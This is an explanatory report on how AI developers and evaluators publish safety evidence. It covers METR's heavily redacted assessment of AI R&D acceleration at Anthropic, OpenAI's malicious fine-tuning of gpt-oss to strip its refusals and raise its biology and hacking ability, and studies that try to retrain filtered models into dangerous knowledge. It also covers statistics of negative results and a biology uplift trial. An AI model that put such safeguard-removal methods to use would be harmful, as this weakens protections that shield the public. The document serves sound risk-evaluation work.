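In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, up from about half that with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR rightly gave these polls very little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly for how the company framed it, and a person who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

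For now, AI mostly helps human researchers. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR also found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

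### What METR could not publish

METR sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In the opening notice of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions, because doing so would have revealed the redacted information.

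Anthropic let METR publish the top two rows of the table, which covered the existence of the speed-up and its approximate size, and held back most of the rest. OpenAI had cut much less from METR's report on GPT-5 a year earlier, when Sato could say that nothing removed had affected the conclusions. METR conceded that readers of the Anthropic assessment would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

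In October, Anthropic announced better publication terms, under which it can redact only narrow categories of what METR's embedded team writes. The assessment shouldn't be taken as a test of those terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said the work on acceleration began well before that arrangement and is separate from it. It isn't yet known how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights.

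#### The August report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that the company had become less confident in that assessment, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

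In the private version, Anthropic put the speed-up closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low but, according to Brinsa, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

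A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, so Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with the indicator. But most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would imagine something like 1.4. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

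The difference mattered for Anthropic's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she wrote that on her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

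Anthropic's decision to withhold its best guess is harder to defend than anything else it kept back. A rival that already knows the figure was "not yet two" gains nothing from learning that the best guess was "just under two". The public would have learned that Anthropic was very close to a threshold the company had set for itself.

### A roadmap for others

McCandlish replied to the November assessment on the day it came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. He admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he thought it would have been wrong to explain exactly what was driving the speed-up, partly because the details were commercially sensitive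 and partly because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He argued that this would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

Suppose METR's full report showed that one change to reinforcement learning had halved the computing power Anthropic needed for a given result. Any rival that read it would quickly try the same change. If METR is right that accelerating progress is dangerous, publishing a detailed account of how to do it would add to the danger. The problem is worse for the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders need it more than anything else in the report, because it bears on whether the speed-up will continue, but competitors could use it as a list of what to fix.

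But the argument is convenient for Anthropic, because the safety reason and the commercial reason justify the same redactions. McCandlish was open about having both, but readers still can't tell whether Anthropic would have published a particular passage if only one had applied. They also can't tell how much Anthropic's rivals already knew. Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether others would have got the knowledge anyway is the right one here, but only someone who had seen the redacted passages and knew the state of research at OpenAI and Google could apply it.

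Anthropic was also about to sell its shares to the public. Investors may well like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before, so the conclusions Anthropic allowed to be published were not obviously the ones it had most reason to fear. Those conclusions could still be right, and McCandlish's account of his motives may be entirely accurate. But readers can infer little from their publication about what Anthropic would do with a more damaging finding.

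Cotra had argued the opposing view on 25 September, six weeks before the assessment appeared, in her essay warning against safety standards that rest on the private judgement of a few people. She wants investigators to produce much more concrete evidence, and to publish as much as they can of the basis for their conclusions, before anyone talks of "verifying" companies' safety claims. She calls this evidence transparency. The public would still have to trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw, but it wouldn't have to trust their scientific judgement.

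She expects three benefits. First, companies would learn from each other. They find out about each other's work mainly through public documents, because it is legally and socially difficult for competitors to exchange detailed information in private. Second, scientists outside the industry, who don't stand to profit from going faster, could take part. Third, the public could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends weeks inside a company and publishes only a verdict, nobody outside can tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient.

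The first of these benefits is uncomfortably close to what McCandlish fears. Publishing enough detail for a rival to copy Anthropic's monitoring system would help safety, but publishing enough to copy its training would help the rival go faster. Cotra's essay is mainly about the first kind of detail, the practices companies use to manage the risk of losing control of AI, and she accepts that intellectual property will force some redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't share its prompts or code. The two positions can therefore be reconciled for a good deal of safety research, but not fully for a study of why a company's models are getting better so quickly, because most of the evidence about the risk would also show rivals how to achieve the same gains.

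Cotra's position is stronger in this case because the evidence was so unsettled. METR wrote that much of the redacted material allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Well-informed people evidently changed their minds after seeing data that everyone else is unable to check.

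This shows that the redactions had serious drawbacks, and that there was good reason to look for a way to publish more than a headline but less than the full 100 pages. It does not show that Anthropic should have published all the pages as they stood.

### Delay, restricted circulation and aggregates

#### Delay

Delaying publication works well when the secret details in a finding lose their value faster than its warning does. This is clearly true of details about a weakness that the developer has since fixed. Training methods also lose value as researchers change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries, so publishing an account of what Anthropic did in the spring of 2026 might be mostly harmless by the end of 2027.

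But evidence about the pace of progress also goes stale. If a company is moving twice as fast as it used to, a six-month delay lets it make as much progress as it once made in a year. After the August report, the public had to wait until November to learn how close to two Anthropic's private estimate had been, and by then the company had finished training two more models. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

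It would make sense to publish conclusions and rough sizes immediately, and the supporting evidence on a date agreed in advance. McCandlish said that Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons of its redactions, so it may release more, but without a deadline it has little reason to decide. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress within weeks. That could be valuable, although the company would again be choosing which evidence to present.

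#### Restricted circulation

A developer can show the full evidence to a few people who agree to keep it secret, as happened with METR's assessment. Anthropic described the general idea in October, when it said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It also said evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In November METR was able to share its conclusions but not the full evidence.

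The full report could be shared beyond one nonprofit. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Unlike METR, legislators could act on what they read. But few of them could judge an estimate of algorithmic efficiency without expert help, and a document that passes through many offices is likely to leak.

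A smaller step would be to give the same 100 pages to a second group of evaluators and have them write their own verdict. If they also arrived at a factor of about two, readers would know that the number didn't depend on METR's particular way of weighing the evidence, and a different result, such as 1.3, would also be useful to know. Anthropic would have to share its secrets with a few more people, but it wouldn't have to publish any of them. Other scientists still couldn't build on the evidence, because they wouldn't have seen it.

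#### Aggregates

An aggregate is a figure that sums up many details without revealing them. In November 2026 OpenAI released one of this kind, the perplexity of its base models. A base model is a model after its first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and before developers train it to follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ as each one came up, the formula is

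perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. If a model gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product would be 1/64 and the perplexity about 2.8. Its average uncertainty would equal that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Publishing a model's perplexity gives competitors a target without revealing the model's size, its training data or how OpenAI trained it. A series of such figures would let outsiders see whether the first stage of training was still producing gains, apart from whatever the company did to the model afterwards. Comparing companies is harder, because they would have to test on the same text, correct for different ways of dividing it into tokens, and make sure their models hadn't seen the text in training.

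Perplexity is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and a perplexity figure can be safe to publish for that reason. A small improvement in predicting text can come with a large improvement in some particular skill, or with none, and readers can't tell from the number whether the model got better at predicting recipes or virology papers. Perplexity also doesn't measure what the model gains from later training, which gives recent agents many of their abilities.

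Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this figure that if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed, and Kwa noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

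This is useful work, and outsiders could do it only because Anthropic had published the figure. But the conclusion depends on the assumption about quality, which nobody outside the company can check. Eight times the code could mean several times as many finished experiments, or about the same number with a lot of extra tests, dashboards and discarded attempts. A second aggregate figure, such as the number of experiments completed each month, would help distinguish these possibilities while revealing very little about how to train a model.

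Evaluators can also combine figures from several companies so that none of them has to reveal its own. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a similar plan to merge assessments of individual developers into public assessments of the whole industry. For a question like acceleration, an average could hide what matters most. If three companies were moving at 1.1 times their old pace and a fourth at three times, the average would be about 1.6, and readers wouldn't know that one company was speeding up far more than the others. Publishing the highest figure without the company's name would be better, though with so few frontier developers, people might guess which one it was.

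For the Anthropic assessment, METR could have asked to publish two estimates, one based only on the evidence it could disclose and one based on all the evidence. If the first had been 1.6 and the second 2.0, readers would have known that the hidden evidence raised the estimate and roughly by how much, and a competitor would have learned nothing about its contents. METR could have done the same for AI's share of the speed-up, or given a range for each redacted quantity. Anthropic would have had to agree, and that may not have been easy, since KSL reports that Anthropic's redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

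## Training an open model to its worst case

Readers of METR's Anthropic assessment had to trust METR, because they couldn't see most of the evidence. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so readers who doubt a finding can test it themselves. But people who want to misuse the model can also modify it, so before the release the developer has to estimate how dangerous they could make it.

### Why an ordinary test is not enough

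Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or control how they use it. The model's training to refuse harmful requests comes with the weights, but users can undo it with further training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), notes that people have already fine-tuned numerous open models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* says the guardrails of all open-weight models can probably be removed.

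Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The framework divides the people who might misuse an open model into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out that these groups affect one another, because a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They therefore recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it. They also recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

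Developers had often used a weaker test, which measured how frequently the released model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), gives Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Its results show that this test can be misleading. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after further training it did better than the expert baseline of about 20%.

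### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI released two sizes of gpt-oss in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It can run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, so many people can use it, though far fewer could retrain it extensively.

Wallace and colleagues studied the larger model. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. The researchers did this training themselves with OpenAI's reinforcement learning system and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

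The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% without a loss of general ability. They then tried separately to raise its capabilities in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not try this for AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and a little more training wouldn't change that.

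In biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They put extra effort into training it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, where early experiments showed it was furthest behind human experts. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver exploits a deliberate security weakness to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated computer networks for the final test, and blocked websites containing the solutions.

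The researchers compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals wouldn't lower its score.

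If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make is less capable than o3, and o3 is below the threshold, then gpt-oss is probably below it too. But this depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and on the tests measuring the abilities that matter.

### What the training achieved

The table combines results from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The two documents report on slightly different versions of the model, so their figures aren't exactly comparable.

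| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | Above the baseline of about 20% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher in the study, lower in the model card | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Mistakes in published protocols | Lower | Below the baseline of 54% |
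| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | Lower | Below the baseline of 36.4% |
| Four tests from SecureBio, on average | About the same | No combined baseline |
| Professional hacking challenges | Three points lower | No human baseline |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | No human baseline, but OpenAI expects a professional could solve all five |

The trained model scored below o3 on most of the tests, but not all. SecureBio, the outside evaluator, also ran longer exercises and had people probe the model by hand. According to the model card, SecureBio found gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth, even though the two models had similar average scores on its four automated tests.

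Malicious fine-tuning substantially improved the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. It improved the cybersecurity scores much less, and the gain on the professional challenges was small enough to be due to chance. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods of training and of choosing among several attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

They had good explanations for this. The original model never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. This makes the cybersecurity result less reassuring for later models, because a model that is better at long tasks may also be better at hacking without being trained for it.

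An attacker can also try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but someone attacking a live network would risk being noticed long before then.

The two documents differ on one detail. The study says every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it had hints, while the model card says no model solved a network even with hints. All the models failed without help, so the main conclusion holds either way, but the difference affects how close to success they appear.

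### How the results entered the release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either area, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. They left the final judgement of the model's risk to OpenAI's wider process, which also considers how attackers might use it and what safeguards are available.

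OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with open models. In biology, the trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the study, but its lead was small. The real lead was probably even smaller, because the researchers hadn't given the other open models the same training and so had probably underestimated what those models could do at worst.

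The timing of the comparison also mattered. When SecureBio did its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available, and the trained gpt-oss generally beat it. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still working, and in follow-up tests OpenAI found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss. The newer models made gpt-oss look like less of an advance, though it was no safer than before.

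Judging each release by what it adds can miss a gradual rise in danger. Ten developers could each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and each correctly report that its contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended considering the absolute level of danger as well.

OpenAI withheld the weights of the maliciously trained models and described the training only in general terms. Some of the biology data was internal. The researchers thought the detail they published would help the public more than it would help attackers.

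The researchers gave reasons they might have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps, and the software around the model was simple. They had not tried putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

### METR's review of the method

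OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, whom it described as an external safety expert, to review its method rather than repeat the training. METR (2025) published an account of its review in October, more than two months after the release.

OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had already tried the method. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a one-hour session. OpenAI received their comments before running the gpt-oss experiments, so the reviewers could still influence the work.

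METR's review was narrow. Its recommendations had to be about catastrophic risk, and about either bringing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests. They also had to be achievable within 14 business days, using data that OpenAI could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented and one of the urgent ones as partly addressed. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 they had called urgent.

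Some of the changes were substantial. METR had asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which tests models on mistakes in published protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it seemed especially important in deciding whether to rate a model High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models did. OpenAI fixed the test and reran every model on it, added training data closer to the test, and reported refusals separately from failures due to lack of ability. OpenAI also added the test based on unpublished protocols, whose answers a model couldn't have found online.

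OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations from the group. One reviewer wanted it to give the model several tries at every test and select the best, but OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further gain. It kept ProtocolQA in the thresholds because it thought the test measured something the others missed. It also declined to count closed models' refusals as zeros when comparing them with open models, because closed models seldom refused its harmless stand-in questions.

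The most important gap METR identified concerned the threshold for rating a model High. METR wanted OpenAI to state what scores would meet it and why. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen and registered them.

METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but it couldn't check whether the resulting scores were below OpenAI's threshold. Suppose the threshold on one test was 50% and the trained model scored 45%. A reader who knew both numbers might ask for another month of training because the margin was narrow, but one told only that the model had stayed below High couldn't tell that result from a score of 10%.

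METR did the review under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked it to delete a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study from its discussion of the unclear thresholds. Keeping drafts confidential is ordinary, but this deletion took out some evidence about the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

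The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but anyone could then train those weights further.

### Models that never learned the material

The gpt-oss study tested whether training could make a capable model more dangerous. In the same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training could teach a model dangerous knowledge it had never acquired. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models.

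Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data, and for others they first removed documents that seemed related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. An efficient version of the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

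The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons. They noticed that a model could score 46% on the usual multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer, when random guessing would score 25%. So they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second format, where the model didn't see the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance.

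The researchers then attacked their own models by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by methods applied after training. Other studies had usually undone those protections within several hundred steps. The filtering had no observed effect on unrelated abilities.

The result is encouraging, but the models were small and less capable than other open models of their size. The questions tested factual knowledge, and making a weapon takes much more than that. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the study's defences held when the researchers combined supplied information with further training.

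O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and anyone able to do that could probably continue for longer. They thought that collecting good data might be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would probably be harder to assemble.

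They had also tried to strengthen the protection by training models on deliberately false biology, which they expected to work partly because an earlier small experiment had succeeded. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and some even raised the models' scores on the biology tests. They published this failure with a possible explanation, which may save other researchers a training run on the same idea.

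OpenAI had filtered the gpt-oss training data too, roughly halving the text in several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model that sees half of the articles on a subject may still learn most of the facts in them, while one that sees hardly any can't.

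#### A result in the other direction

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that further training could cheaply restore some of the knowledge excluded from Evo 2, an open model that works with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data.

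The researchers trained a version of Evo 2 with about seven billion parameters on some of the missing viruses and tested it on related species it hadn't seen. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on a single chip, the model predicted the unseen species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training.

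The recovery was much weaker for more distant relatives. In one experiment, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, but it stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations. They measured the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results, where 1 means the model ranked every mutation correctly and about 0 means its predictions were useless. About 29 hours of computing raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of another biological model trained on unfiltered data. The filter had therefore lost most of its effect on this test. But a correlation of 0.164 is weak, so neither model was good at the task.

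Filtering may have affected the language models differently because of how closely the removed material resembled what was left. Related viruses share much of their structure, so a model can learn a lot about some from a few examples of others. A fact about laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents, and a model may be unable to work it out from the rest. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the studies also used different models, tests and amounts of training. Together, the studies suggest that a developer can't assume filtering will protect one kind of model just because it protected another.

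In 2026, researchers were still working out what to filter. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences available, but point out that nobody has established which training material produces which abilities. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software tool that tries to trace this. Its developers took a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues, trained it further on biology text, and used the tool to rank the pieces of text by how much they had affected the model's score on biosecurity questions. When they repeated the training without the top 10%, the model's error on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This suggests that developers might eventually be able to remove less material and still get much of the benefit, though the experiment didn't test whether the original protection would hold.

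### What public weights add to a negative result

The work in *Bergson* was possible because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models and code. They also published the unfiltered model, so other researchers can check what difference the filter made. They withheld the documents that the filter had removed, in case they were useful to someone with bad intentions.

When an outside evaluator finds nothing dangerous in a closed model, nobody else can check the result unless the developer agrees. The evaluator may lose access after two weeks, so it can't try a better method it thinks of a month later. Because gpt-oss is open, a researcher who doubts OpenAI's result can, even years later, try what Wallace and colleagues left out, such as larger training sets or better software. If the researcher succeeds, that will show the first result was too reassuring. If several capable teams try different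 methods and fail, the original finding becomes much more convincing.

These teams also don't need permission to publish. METR needed none for its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen. The same freedom lets governments work quickly. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that NIST, the American standards institute, tested the model in November 2025, the same month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it.

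But published weights don't make every study easy to repeat. Someone who wants to reproduce the gpt-oss experiment lacks OpenAI's training system and internal data, and may need millions of dollars. A university group that spends $5,000 and finds nothing has added little, because OpenAI had already found little with far more effort, though a success on that budget would be important. The attack on the filtered models, which took 17 hours on two chips, is much easier to repeat and extend.

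According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), secrecy about how evaluators ran a test makes its results hard to verify or compare. Public weights partly solve this problem because other researchers can test the model without the original training method. But if they get a different result, they may not be able to tell which difference in method caused it.

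A lack of reports that an open model can be made dangerous shouldn't count as a negative result, because someone who finds a way to do it may keep quiet, for good reasons or very bad ones. Repeated tests would do more good before the weights are public than after.

Developers can get some of the benefit earlier by releasing a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write this account, so it isn't independent. But the order is sensible, because several outside groups could try to make a model dangerous while the company can still withhold the weights.

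### How long the finding lasts

The gpt-oss result applies to one model and roughly the amount of effort OpenAI put in. It gives little reassurance about a stronger model, even one from the same company, and will give less about gpt-oss itself once attackers have better training methods. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training data, methods, design or tools, instead of relying on an earlier assessment.

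Open models have improved quickly since then. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that they were about six to twelve months behind closed ones. By November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update estimated the gap at less than a year and shrinking. OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High in biology in July 2025. If the gap stayed below a year, open models with similar general ability to ChatGPT Agent would have appeared by about the middle of 2026. General ability doesn't guarantee skill in biology, and filtering could keep a capable model weak in that area, but a developer can no longer assume that an open model will be well below the threshold.

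The change is easier to see in cybersecurity. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a test by government agencies in 2026. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies had considered the most capable open model for cyber tasks as of June, reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so the difference in steps understates how far K3 was behind the American models. The agencies nevertheless concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

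The trained gpt-oss had failed on all five of OpenAI's simulated networks a year or so earlier. The agencies used a different test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but comparing a new open model with o3 would now reveal little about whether it was safe to release. Wallace and colleagues had already written that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold, and that releasing models safely would then probably require new methods and better defences in the rest of society.

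## What a negative result shows and why to publish it

A model that fails all 30 of its attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of almost 10%. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest plausible success rate, the evaluator looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

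*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 attempts, *p* is 9.5%, which is called the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Even at a success rate of 9.5%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator can lower the 9.5% bound by running more attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts at that rate |
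|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% |

The same arithmetic helps an evaluator plan a test. If a developer would consider a 2% success rate dangerous, the evaluator needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With only 30 attempts, the evaluator would more likely than not see none and might report that the model can't do the task.

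Attempts are often less independent than the formula assumes. If an evaluator gives a model three tries at each of ten exercises, and the model fails each exercise the same way every time, the 30 failures provide little more evidence than ten would.

The bound also applies only to the setup the evaluator tested. Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts without tools and then all 30 attempts with them. The first result has the tighter bound, but the second may be more useful because an attacker would use tools. Another 3,000 attempts without tools would only tighten the bound for the less important setup. Asking the released gpt-oss more biology questions would have been similarly uninformative, since it refused to answer them.

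### Measuring uplift in people

Many capability thresholds concern what people could do with a model's help. To measure this, researchers run human uplift studies, which randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare the results. An evaluator can run a model hundreds of times in a night, but a volunteer may need weeks to produce one result. The researchers also have to estimate two success rates instead of one, which takes more data.

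The best-known early studies tested planning rather than laboratory work. In early 2024, the American think tank RAND found no significant difference between biological attack plans written by teams with language models and those written by teams with only the internet. The models refused to answer some of RAND's participants, which could have hidden a benefit. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

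A difference is "not significant" when chance could plausibly explain it, and in a small study chance can explain quite a large difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for having too few participants, lacking control groups or using methods that cannot be compared.

### The Active Site trial

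In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

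Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a relatively safe virus. Together, the tasks model how someone could make a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for the separate tasks.

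| Task | With models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The people with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled. They also got further through the intermediate steps. On the main outcome, their success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people completed the core tasks that two more completions in the group with models would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

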